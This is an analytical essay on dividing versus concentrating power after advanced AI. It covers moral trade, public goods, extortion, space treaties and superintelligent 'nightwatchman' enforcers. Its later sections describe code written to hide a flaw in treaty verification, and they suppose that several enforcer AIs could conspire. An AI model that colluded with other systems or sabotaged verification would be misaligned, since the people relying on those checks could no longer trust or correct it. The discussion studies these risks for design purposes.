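Resources could also be worth more than twice as much when a holder has twice as many. Wei Dai's example comes from the physics of computing. A computer that erases information produces *entropy*, a measure of disorder, and has to put it somewhere, usually by giving off heat. A black hole can hold an enormous amount of entropy. According to Wolfram's *Black Hole Entropy*, that amount rises with the square of the black hole's mass. For one with no spin or charge, the formula reduces to:

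S = 4πGkM² / (ħc)

Here S is the entropy, M is the mass and the other letters are physical constants. Dai argued that if entropy is the limit on computing, the total computing a civilization can do grows with the square of the mass it gathers in one place.

Two holders with one unit of mass each could then do 1 + 1 = 2 units of computing separately, but 4 if they pooled their mass. With 100 equal holders, keeping everything separate would lose 99% of the possible computing, even if no one fought or burned any fuel. A holder with 1% of the mass would get 0.0001 of the pooled total if power stayed divided, compared with an average of 0.01 from a lottery for sole power. A treaty that pooled the mass and divided the computing equally would also give each holder 0.01, without the gamble.

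MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it very implausible that moral value grows faster than resources. Someone who thought it did could accept a high risk of extinction for the chance to settle space slightly faster. Dai's example doesn't need that view, since value can be linear in computing while the laws of physics let computing grow faster than resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that returns may rise or fall at some scales, but expect them to be roughly constant at the largest.

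The size of the effect is uncertain. Gathering the mass would use energy, and computers can also give off waste heat into cold, empty space. The expansion of the universe limits pooling too, because it carries clusters of galaxies apart. Holders that each owned whole clusters might therefore lose little by staying independent. But two holders that split a single cluster evenly and never pooled their halves would lose half of the computing it could support.

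## Gains from trade between holders of different values

Holders who waste part of what they own can still gain overall if trade makes the rest worth more to them. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't find it hard to give up meat. Victoria cares about poverty, but not enough to give 1% of her income. They agree that she will give the 1% and he will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they consider much more important.

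Another of Ord's examples is closer to an arms race. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. Even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective, each sees the two political donations together as worth only $500 to their own side, and prefers the deal if a dollar for Oxfam is worth more than 25 cents for the campaign. Two holders of advanced AI could do the same with the resources they would otherwise put into weapons that cancel out.

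Moral trade requires more trust than ordinary trade. If Paul promises Victoria that he will give up meat in return for something he values, she has to believe that he is keeping his promise. She can check now and then, and they could each put down a deposit that they would lose by cheating. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which no contract can guarantee. Ord thinks the gains from moral trade could be large but doubts that they could match those from ordinary trade. So far there has been very little moral trade. The website Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main American parties before the 2012 election and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades.

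### Trade as a route to a very good future

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the most likely way to reach a very good future is for some people to find the right values and then trade with everyone else. They think the best futures are too narrow a target to hit by accident, and they doubt that most people will come to agree on the target. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people don't want to act on it. If there isn't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both want to maximize happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

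Trade requires much less agreement. A minority with the right values could trade for what it cares about most with holders who care about other things. For example, one side could take the Milky Way and the other the remaining galaxies. Some holders might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Superintelligent advisers could find such deals easily and might be able to make them unbreakable. MacAskill used to think the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he puts it at about 5–10%, with the large caveat that he sets aside the risk of vast suffering.

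This argument favours divided power, because trade can help the right values only if someone who has them also has something to offer. If, for example, one person in 1,000 has those values and holders are a random sample of people, the chance that at least one holder has them is 1% with ten holders, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. For the same reason, having more holders makes it more likely that at least one would start a disaster such as vacuum decay.

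### Hybrid goods

Two holders with linear values can't gain by dividing up galaxies according to preference if every galaxy is equally useful to both. They can still gain if they find a *hybrid good*, a use of resources that satisfies both sets of values. For example, if one holder cares only about pleasure and the other only about freedom, they could fill both their galaxies with people who are very happy and very free, instead of each filling its own galaxy with only what it values.

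Two holders with a galaxy each could fill both galaxies with a hybrid society. If that society is 99.999% as good as the ideal by each holder's values, each gets almost exactly twice as much value as it would from its own galaxy alone. Two holders can't more than double their value, because they have only two galaxies. If the hybrid is 60% as good, each gains only 20%, and below 50% they do better keeping their galaxies separate. A hundredfold gain would require at least 100 holders and a society that was nearly ideal by 100 different sets of values. Such a society probably doesn't exist in most cases.

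Holders with similar values may have the least to gain from trading with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Neither would see much value in compromising with the other, but either might easily strike a deal with someone who cared mostly about the environment.

### Goods that everyone values a little

A *moral public good* is something that many people value for moral reasons, whoever provides it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) argues that these goods could allow much larger gains from trade than hybrid goods do. In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create flourishing civilizations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of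 their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilizations.

Without an agreement, each person runs simulations and gets one galaxy's worth of value. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is worth 1,000 galaxies of simulations to them. In general, if N people each value their own projects k times as much as the shared good, switching multiplies everyone's value by N/k. If N and k are both a million, they gain nothing by switching.

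Another of Forethought's examples extends the one about the person who buys basics first and then simulations. There are now 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them, and they value simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good:

| Who controls the money | Spent on basics | Spent on simulations | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
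| 10 billion people without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement completely changes what the money buys, but by the example's formula it makes each person only about 1.9 times as well off, because the number of people is only twice k.

Forethought thinks a k of a few thousand or a few million is quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. A dozen holders would then be far too few to gain from switching to the shared good. If k were 1,000 and all 12 switched, each would get about 1% of the value it had before.

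The parties could also be citizens of a single world government, who could vote to tax themselves to fund the shared good and get the whole gain without any waste from rivalry. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely under a government, or a fairly small number of governments, that can collect taxes. It warns against a world of millions of independent polities that nobody can compel to contribute. Moral public goods are a strong argument against a dictator, but not against a singleton whose citizens share power.

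The shared good also has to be worth having, and people might instead agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave large regions of space empty. They might also prefer to fund something that only their own group values. Suppose a nationalist values national projects at a hundredth as much as simulations, and the universal good at a ten-thousandth. Cooperating with 1 billion fellow nationalists is then worth ten times as much to this person as cooperating with all 10 billion people. Even if people made such agreements within each nation, the nations could still compete with one another.

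### Why people don't pay voluntarily

In the example with a million galaxies, each owner does slightly better by cheating. If the other 999,999 contribute to the shared good, an owner who runs simulations instead gets a total of about 1,001 rather than 1,000. But if every owner runs simulations, each gets 1. The economist Milton Friedman described this *free-rider problem* in 1962, when he wrote that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided that everyone else did. In the post *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines nobles who would all prefer that every noble gave to the peasants, though none finds it worthwhile to give alone. He concludes that the state's ability to force people to pay is essential to how it feeds the hungry.

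Forethought at first hoped that superintelligent AI could solve the problem with voluntary contracts. An *assurance contract* commits its signers to pay only if enough people sign. If it requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but one mistaken or stubborn person can stop the project. If it requires only 90%, people are tempted not to sign and to let others pay.

Forethought modelled 1,000 people who can each promise $1 under a 90% rule and who value the shared good at 1% as much as their own projects. A successful contract would give each of them at least $9 worth of value. In the equilibrium where people sign at random, each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only 33% of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001% as much as their own projects, success would bring each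 person $900 of value for $1, but the contract succeeds only about 0.1% of the time. (The article gives 0.001%, but its own equation gives this figure.)

A *dominant assurance contract* also pays signers a small bonus if too few people sign. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* presents this as a tool entrepreneurs could use to create public goods. Forethought replies that the bonus helps people who fear the contract will fail, but doesn't reduce the temptation to hold out and benefit if enough others sign.

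Perfect enforcement isn't enough either, because a court can hold people only to contracts they have chosen to sign. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato 2008) gives an example with two people who each pay according to how much they value a shared good. One of them starts with 3 units. If both take part, this person pays 2 units, the two of them fund 5 units of the good, and this person's payoff is 4.2. By staying out, this person keeps all 3 units, enjoys the 3 units of the good that the other person funds, and gets 5.2. In the economies the paper studies, cases where everyone wants to take part become rarer as the group grows and eventually disappear.

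Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, found that a fully efficient agreement is possible in a similar model, but that even tiny transaction costs can prevent it. When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game, the results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, especially in larger groups.

Advanced technology could make free-riding easier. A holder that expected someone to offer a contract for providing a shared good could change its own values so that it no longer cared about the good. The organizer would see that this holder had no reason to sign and would leave it out, so the holder could keep its resources while others provided what it used to want. But every holder has the same incentive, and if they all did this, nobody would contribute. The organizer could promise in advance to include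 everyone who had ever cared about the good, but holders might change their values before the organizer made that promise.

Forethought also discusses *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which needs no contract. The idea is that the universe or multiverse may contain huge numbers of agents who make decisions in similar ways. One agent's choice to fund the shared good, or to free-ride, would then be evidence that many others are making the same choice, even though the agent can't affect them. If this reasoning is right, even a dictator could have a strong reason to fund the shared good, and moral public goods would be a much weaker reason to divide power. But the argument depends on disputed ideas about how to make decisions, and on how closely such distant agents resemble one another.

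### Preferences for which the result fails

Cheaper shared goods don't help if people spend a fixed share of their budget on them. Someone who gives 5% of their income to charity regardless of what it achieves won't give more when an agreement multiplies the effect of each dollar. Forethought thinks this describes many people today, since they rarely give much more after learning that some charities are far more effective than they had thought.

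Spreading power can also reduce the resources that go to the shared good if people want only a limited amount for themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person wants 1 unit for themselves before giving anything away. A dictator keeps 1 unit and gives 999 to the shared good. A hundred people with equal shares keep 100 units in total and give 900. An agreement between them doesn't change this unless it makes giving attractive enough for them to sacrifice that first unit.

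When returns diminish more gradually, the result depends mainly on whether holders can make agreements. As an illustration, suppose that each person's value is √x + 0.1√y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Forethought's equations then give these results:

| Who controls the resources | Share spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One person | 1% |
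| 100 people without an agreement | 0.01% |
| 100 people with an agreement | 50% |

Dividing power multiplies spending on the shared good by about 50 if people can make an agreement, and cuts it to about a hundredth if they can't.

### How much waste trade can offset

Let g be the number of times trade multiplies the value that holders get from their resources, and let d be the fraction of resources that competition wastes. Divided power is then worth g(1 − d) to each holder, compared with 1 if the holders neither traded nor wasted anything. Divided power comes out ahead if d is less than 1 − 1/g:

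| Value after trade, as a multiple of value before (g) | Break-even waste |
|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 0% |
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

A holder with linear values would value a fair lottery for sole power at 1 on this scale, so the table also shows the most waste that such a holder would accept to keep power divided. A perfect hybrid good between two holders raises this limit to 50%, and a thousandfold gain from a moral public good raises it to 99.9%.

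However, the thousandfold gain requires a million parties, and waste can also grow with their number. In the contest model where n equal rivals can seize everything the others produce, with r = 1, they keep only 1/n of their resources. With N rivals, this reduces the gain from N/k to 1/k, so a million holders with a k of 1,000 would end up with a thousandth of the value they could have had without trade or waste. In Dai's two-galaxy race, the loss is always less than half, so the same trade would leave them at least 500 times better off.

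An agreement on how to use resources could reduce the waste from fighting over them. If every owner of a galaxy must spend it on the same shared good, and all are equally good at producing it, a holder gains nothing by taking a galaxy from someone else. But the agreement would have to bind anyone who conquered a galaxy as well as its original owner. It also wouldn't restrain locust-like holders, which don't value the shared good.

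### Threats against what others value

Paying people to stop doing something can encourage others to start. Ord notes that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might take it up in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A holder could go further and threaten to create something that another holder abhors. Suppose B cares about animals and A does not. If A spends 1 unit of resources on mistreating animals, B considers this as bad as losing 20 units. If B believes A will do it, A can demand almost 20 units for holding back. If B pays, A spends nothing on cruelty.

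*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that when A threatens B to extract a payment, the payoffs resemble those of bargaining over a trade, because both sides prefer a payment to A carrying out the threat. Unlike in a trade, B would have been better off if A had never existed. If B refuses to pay, A might carry out the threat to convince others that its threats are credible.

A few such cases could cancel a large amount of good. Suppose trade doubles the value of two holders' resources and competition wastes 20% of them, so that under divided power each gets 1.6 times the value of its original resources. Suppose each also spends 1% of its original resources on carrying out threats against the other, and this does 100 times as much harm per unit as ordinary spending does good. Each is left with 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.58, which is less than the 1 it would have with no trade and no waste.

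MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if threats use up even a small but meaningful share of resources, a mostly great future is unlikely on any view that gives bad things much more weight than good ones. If something prevented such threats, they think trade could lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except linear ones. People with good values could also lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat, because they may be less willing to make threats.

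More holders mean more opportunities for threats and a greater chance that at least one holder is willing to make them. Ten holders form 90 pairs of a possible threatener and victim, while 1,000 form 999,000. Cooperation on a shared good may add to the danger by making it easier to threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike. But a victim facing many possible threateners has a stronger reason to refuse them all, because giving in to one would encourage the rest. There is little public research on which effect is stronger, partly because researchers worry that discussing threats could make them more common.

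One proposed defence against threats is to give extortionists a harmless target. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines someone who adds a meaningless goal to her values, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If she cares enough about this, extortionists will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. She may still have to pay, but if she refuses and they carry out the threat, they will only make a sphere.

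This works only if threateners believe that her new goal is real, and the goal should leave threats as profitable as before. If it made threats less profitable, someone might punish her for adopting it, and if it made them more profitable, she would face more of them. With many holders, the new goals would also have to overlap in the same way as the original ones. Otherwise a threatener could still put more pressure on a whole family by threatening someone they all love than by threatening each member's separate sphere.

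Holders could also commit never to give in to threats, or agree to punish anyone who makes them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* recommends starting earlier, with work on AI designs less prone to destructive conflict, research on decision theory, and better coordination between AI laboratories and security within them.

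### Why trade helps least where competition is worst

Most large trades depend on the same conditions that would let holders stop competing. A holder that can't trust its neighbour to keep an arms treaty also can't trust it to help build a hybrid society. A holder that expects an attack will put its resources into weapons before it contributes to anything shared, and nobody will give much for a galaxy that the seller could take back. Moral public goods probably require even more, because someone may have to force holders to contribute, and an authority strong enough to do that would be close to a singleton.

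A threat can work if the victim believes the threatener will act, even if the victim doesn't trust them. Technology that made promises unbreakable would help holders to trade and disarm, but it could also make their threats more believable. An agreement to use such technology would have to rule out binding threats from the start.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, holders can enforce agreements, trade doubles the value of their resources and they waste nothing, so divided power is worth 2. In the other, they can't make agreements, they gain nothing from trade and competition wastes 80% of their resources, so divided power is worth 0.2. The average is 1.1, slightly better than a guaranteed 1, but trade does nothing to reduce the loss in the bad future. A holder whose utility is the square root of this value would average only 0.93 and would prefer the guaranteed 1.

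## Ways to keep many holders of power without rivalry

Holders could trade more and fight less if something enforced their agreements, but anything strong enough to do that starts to resemble a singleton. Whether accepting it would defeat the purpose of dividing power depends on what the division is for. The word *multipolar* runs together two things: how many different values have a share of the future, and whether the holders of those values compete without a common rule. All four combinations are possible:

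| | No common rule | A common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Many values have a share | Star systems with different ways of life, each keeping whatever it can grab and defend | A federation whose members live as they like but may not race or attack one another |
| One kind of value dominates | Locust-like settlers who all want to expand and race each other to do it | A dictator who remakes every galaxy to one design |

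Whether holders of power fight doesn't depend only on how similar their values are. Locust-like settlers can share values and still fight, while people in a liberal democracy disagree about religion and still use the same courts.

The insurance argument for dividing power depends mainly on many values having a share of that power, while most of the waste comes from the lack of common rules. Holders might therefore keep much of the insurance and avoid much of the waste by agreeing on rules about racing, fighting and copying, and on little else. They would no longer be fully independent, and strong enough rules would make them a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

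### Dividing space before anyone leaves

Rivals have divided unexplored territory before. Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had negotiated a line between their claims, as *Carving up the future* recounts. They had no maps, and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. This may have made it easier to agree, because neither side knew which half was worth more. The treaty took no account of the people who already lived there. It also gave nothing to France and England, and they later ignored it.

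Holders of advanced AI could agree to divide up space. In Dai's two-galaxy model, an agreed split would save the 25% that the rivals otherwise burn, because neither would gain by arriving first. Every holder able to launch probes would have to join, or outsiders could take whatever the members left for later. Members could watch for cheating as long as all launches started from the solar system. Later, a colony near a border could send ships across it, and the owner on the other side might not find out for millions of years. The treaty would then depend on strong defences or on rules that the settlers took with them.

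The treaty would also have to decide who gets what. If it based shares on the places holders already occupied, they would race to occupy more, as Alaska's fishermen raced to build catch records. Equal shares would avoid this, and dividing 20 billion galaxies among 8 billion people would give each person two and a half.

Drawing lots could settle who gets the better galaxies. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots in the 1970s and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Owners of galaxies couldn't take turns, but they could each draw a mixture of near and distant ones.

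An auction would instead give each galaxy to the highest bidder. Suppose one holder values a galaxy at 100 and another values it at 50. In the all-pay contest described earlier, they use up resources worth 37.5 on average. In an ordinary auction, the first holder pays slightly more than 50 and the second pays nothing. No resources are lost, because the payment goes to somebody else, perhaps to everyone equally.

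Auctions and tradable shares could make today's inequality permanent. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It describes this as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* welcomes most of the plan but objects to its ending, in which some people buy up other people's galaxies, and wealth from before advanced AI becomes a permanent claim on space. A ban on selling shares would prevent this, but it would also stop people who care mostly about Earth from trading away distant galaxies they have little use for.

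Claims to galaxies may not last. *On owning galaxies* describes a scenario in which policymakers ask superintelligent advisers how to reach the far future safely, and the advice leads to new forms of government and economic life. Those governments might not honour a deed to a galaxy. A holder that doubted its deed would have a reason to occupy the galaxy quickly, which would restart the race to occupy galaxies.

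### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The main existing law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which appears in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. The treaty lets all states explore and use space but forbids them to acquire territory there, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. States could not divide the galaxies into national territories without changing this rule, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

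Under the Outer Space Treaty, whoever launches a machine or builds one on an asteroid still owns it, but doesn't own the ground beneath it. The treaty has no rule on who owns metal the machine digs up. States must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, however, MacAskill writes that nobody is sure which private uses of resources would break the treaty. He describes the current American position as very permissive.

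The treaty also gives little help with enforcement. Members may visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies after giving notice, but that right does not explicitly cover machines floating freely in space, where a Dyson swarm would be. A member can withdraw with one year's notice. The swarm in Stone's example, which grows 80-fold in four years, would triple during the notice period.

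Bostrom and Shulman think states should supplement the treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over resources in space. MacAskill suggests that new space laws include a clause allowing travel or claims beyond the solar system only with international agreement. Few officials expect such travel soon, so the clause might meet little resistance. Other limits could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

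He also favours agreements that expire unless the parties renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join partly because they knew the first terms were temporary. An expiry date on an agreement to divide up space would reassure holders who feared a bad bargain, but it would also give them a reason to prepare for the agreement's end.

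### AI systems that enforce a treaty

Holders who don't trust one another could jointly build AI systems, which Bostrom and Shulman call *treaty bots*, to enforce their agreements. These could address arms races and wars caused by commitment problems. Everyone with a dangerous arsenal would have to accept the bots, which would need access to any site that could hide weapons.

The obvious danger is that one party hides a flaw in the shared machine. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write code that looks harmless to experts but isn't. The 2015 scenario was two countries dismantling nuclear weapons, using a program that would measure each object and report only whether it was a warhead. Assadi reports that the winning entry secretly changed how much data the program compared, so a country could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead and claim credit for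 destroying a weapon it still had.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when parties use a bot to enforce a bargain, the less skilled party should design it and the more skilled party should inspect it. The designer is then less able to hide a trick, and the inspector is better able to find one. This fails if the less skilled party cannot build a capable enough bot. Bostrom and Shulman also expect AI to be more useful for enforcing a bargain than for reaching one, since each side could still hold out for better terms.

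Deposits are a simpler form of security. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for countries to deposit money when they sign an environmental treaty and lose it if they break the rules. A deposit deters cheating only if it is worth more than the cheater would gain. Before settlement begins, no holder has anything worth as much as a billion galaxies, so a deposit could not deter cheating that would gain that much.

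Treaty bots on Earth would be of little use in a distant colony. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out, and each might prefer to let someone else respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes sending an enforcer with every probe. The paper develops a suggestion from the space supplement to *AI 2040* and takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and enforces contracts.

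Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent *nightwatchman*. It would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony and monitor the growth of industry and the creation of new AI systems. Any probe the colony launched would have to carry a copy and obey the rules against racing. The nightwatchman would also stop anyone from seizing others' property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or attempting something like vacuum decay. The colony would govern itself in everything else.

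Colonies could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce trades. Suppose two people 2 million light-years apart each promise to use some of their resources as the other wishes. If one cheats from the start, the other keeps honoring the deal for at least 2 million years before finding out. A local nightwatchman could stop the cheating at once.

The arrangement would address war, arms races and the race for space if everyone able to launch probes accepted it. One probe that left without a nightwatchman could found a line of colonies outside the arrangement. The other colonies would then have to rely on their own defences, which would not protect them from vacuum decay.

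### Limits on speed and copying

A speed limit would let everyone arrive in the same order while using fewer resources. If all holders agreed not to exceed a Lorentz factor of 10, they would travel about 0.5% more slowly than at a factor of 100. That would put about 1.5% of the reachable volume out of range if they relaunched often enough to keep up their speed, and more if they coasted. But a holder that cheated by travelling at a factor of 100 would reach a galaxy 1 billion light-years away 5 million years before its rivals, long enough to settle all of it. The limit would therefore need nearly perfect enforcement.

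Inspectors at a launch site could enforce a speed limit on probes by checking how much energy each one received. They would also have to count the probes, because holders could otherwise obey the limit and still waste their resources on enormous fleets. Every colony could become a launch site, so inspectors would have to travel to the colonies too.

One way to reduce competition through population growth is to limit the copying of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that such limits would be urgent, because no government could promise everyone an income if anyone could create a million new recipients overnight. Similarly, in a country of 1 million voters, a party with 1,000 loyal digital supporters could win a majority by copying each of them about 1,000 times.

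Officials would need to see what happens inside private computers, perhaps through the AI inspectors described earlier. Chips and power supplies might be easier to count than minds. Bostrom and Shulman add that a government could restrict the political power of illegal copies, so that nobody gained votes by making them. Holders that could attack one another would all have to accept similar limits. A colony beyond reach could ignore the limits unless its nightwatchman enforced them.

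### Votes and taxes

A single elected government with the power to tax could in principle prevent all four kinds of loss, and could also pay for moral public goods, provided it governed everyone with substantial resources. Forethought doubts that social pressure could replace taxes, since such pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. Some tax evasion would do little harm, so the government could check tax payments much less strictly than experiments that might destroy a galaxy.

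Majority rule alone does not protect a variety of values, because a minority can end up paying for things it doesn't care about while the things it does care about go unfunded. A constitution could reduce this problem by guaranteeing each group a share of resources and letting voters decide only how to spend the rest.

Distance limits elections more severely. Because space is expanding, light that leaves now can reach only galaxies within a certain distance, measured in today's distances. If a message goes to a galaxy more than half that far away, no reply can ever get back. Only an eighth of the reachable volume is within half that distance, so settlers in the other seven eighths could never send a vote home, even if they had travelled at almost the speed of light.

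The home civilization could still send instructions to many of its colonies. A warning about a newly discovered danger, sent a billion years from now, could reach about five sixths of the volume reachable today. Colonies outside that volume would have only the rules they left with and whatever they learned from neighbours.

### Who controls the enforcer

An enforcer able to stop every race would hold more power than any government in history. Whoever captured it could rule everyone, and a mistake in its rules could last forever. Carlsmith warns that too little control lets harmful competitors spread, while too much can crush growth and experiment. He compares heavy control to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

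Carlsmith also warns against comparing realistic competition with idealized control. People who ask for a wise and limited authority may get an incompetent one, or one that protects its own position like a guild. Any such authority would need great foresight, and its own departments and ideas could still compete with one another. Yet some control may be necessary even if locust-like settlers never appear, because somebody has to stop sadists and people with weapons that could destroy everything.

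A bad world government might also be unusually stable. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that the people and rulers of a global totalitarian state would have no outside example of a better way to live. The state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even help it survive.

Forethought's main answer is to give the enforcer, or nightwatchman, a very narrow job. But it would probably have to monitor every large industrial site to find hidden weapons or launchers, so its surveillance would be much broader than its rules. The rules are also hard to write. A commenter on *AI 2040* notes that its space supplement says defining torture and slavery is difficult and might take help from superintelligence. People will find ways around rules that are too loose, and rules that are too strict may forbid things that later generations would be right to want. Forethought would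 probably oppose the nightwatchmen if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only the agreed rules.

Another answer is to divide control of the enforcer. Bostrom and Shulman say that only several groups acting together should build and control autonomous AI security forces. The nightwatchmen could also have different designs, though Forethought points out that more designs mean a greater chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose that each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw:

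| Arrangement | Chance that at least one colony is unprotected | Chance that every colony is |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| 100 designs, each in a hundredth of the colonies | 63% | Almost zero |
| The same three designs in every colony, where any two can overrule the third | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Using 100 designs is safer than using one if the damage from an unprotected colony would stay local, but more dangerous if one such colony could destroy everything. Three designs that check one another are safer than a single design in both cases, as long as their flaws are independent. The flaws might not be independent, since the designers could share a mistaken assumption, and the three systems could also conspire.

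The risk of making a mistake permanent is a reason to wait before sending anything. If everyone waited 1,000 years to write better rules, they would lose only about one part in 5 million of the reachable volume to the expansion of space. The hard part is making everyone wait, which requires an enforcer in the solar system.

The nightwatchmen could also be temporary. Forethought suggests that they switch themselves off once settlers have reached everything they can and the expansion of space has separated the galaxies. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, and most lives may come after that point. But nobody would be left to stop cruelty inside a galaxy.

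A civilization that restrained itself could still meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepts that the civilization might then lose to them or have to join an arms race, but guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

### Whether some rivalry is worth keeping

Some people think rivalry is worth keeping despite its harms because it corrects errors. Bostrom lists ways in which a world of many states recovers from one state's mistakes, but only some of them require rivalry. Even without it, people can leave a failing state if they have somewhere to go, and reformers can point to a better example if one exists. A common rule could protect both by keeping societies different and their borders open, and Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might do this deliberately. It could also let companies compete for customers and politicians for votes.

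It could not replace the threat of an outside power that might overtake it. Assadi cites Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors would slowly decay, as old companies and legal systems often do. If a lack of rivals cut economic growth from 2% to 1% a year, output after a century would be 63% lower than with 2% growth. That is a far larger loss than the 2.5% of output that countries now spend on their armed forces.

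Slow growth matters much less over the very long run, because even a delay of thousands of years would put few galaxies out of reach. Permanent mistakes matter more. If a single order had a 10% chance of making a mistake that destroyed 80% of the future's value, and rivals would always correct that mistake, rivalry would be worth keeping as long as it wasted less than 8% of all resources. That threshold is higher than today's military spending but much lower than the 25% loss in Dai's race.

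Rivals in space might not correct such mistakes. If defence is much easier than attack, the powers in other galaxies cannot intervene in a galaxy that has gone wrong, and news of their example may take millions of years to reach it. They can intervene if attack is easier, but then they also have to keep arming against one another.

Rivalry on Earth could also become more damaging. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if digital minds set the pace of society, wars and revolutions might happen as often in those minds' experienced time as they historically have in ours. For minds running 1,000 times faster than people, one major upheaval per century of experience would mean one about every five weeks on the calendar.

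Competition also corrects only the mistakes that make a holder weaker. A government may fall behind its rivals if it neglects its industry, but it may pull ahead by overworking its digital citizens. When an audience member suggested to Carlsmith that markets reward goodness by giving people what they want, he replied that markets serve whoever can pay, whether or not those buyers want anything good.
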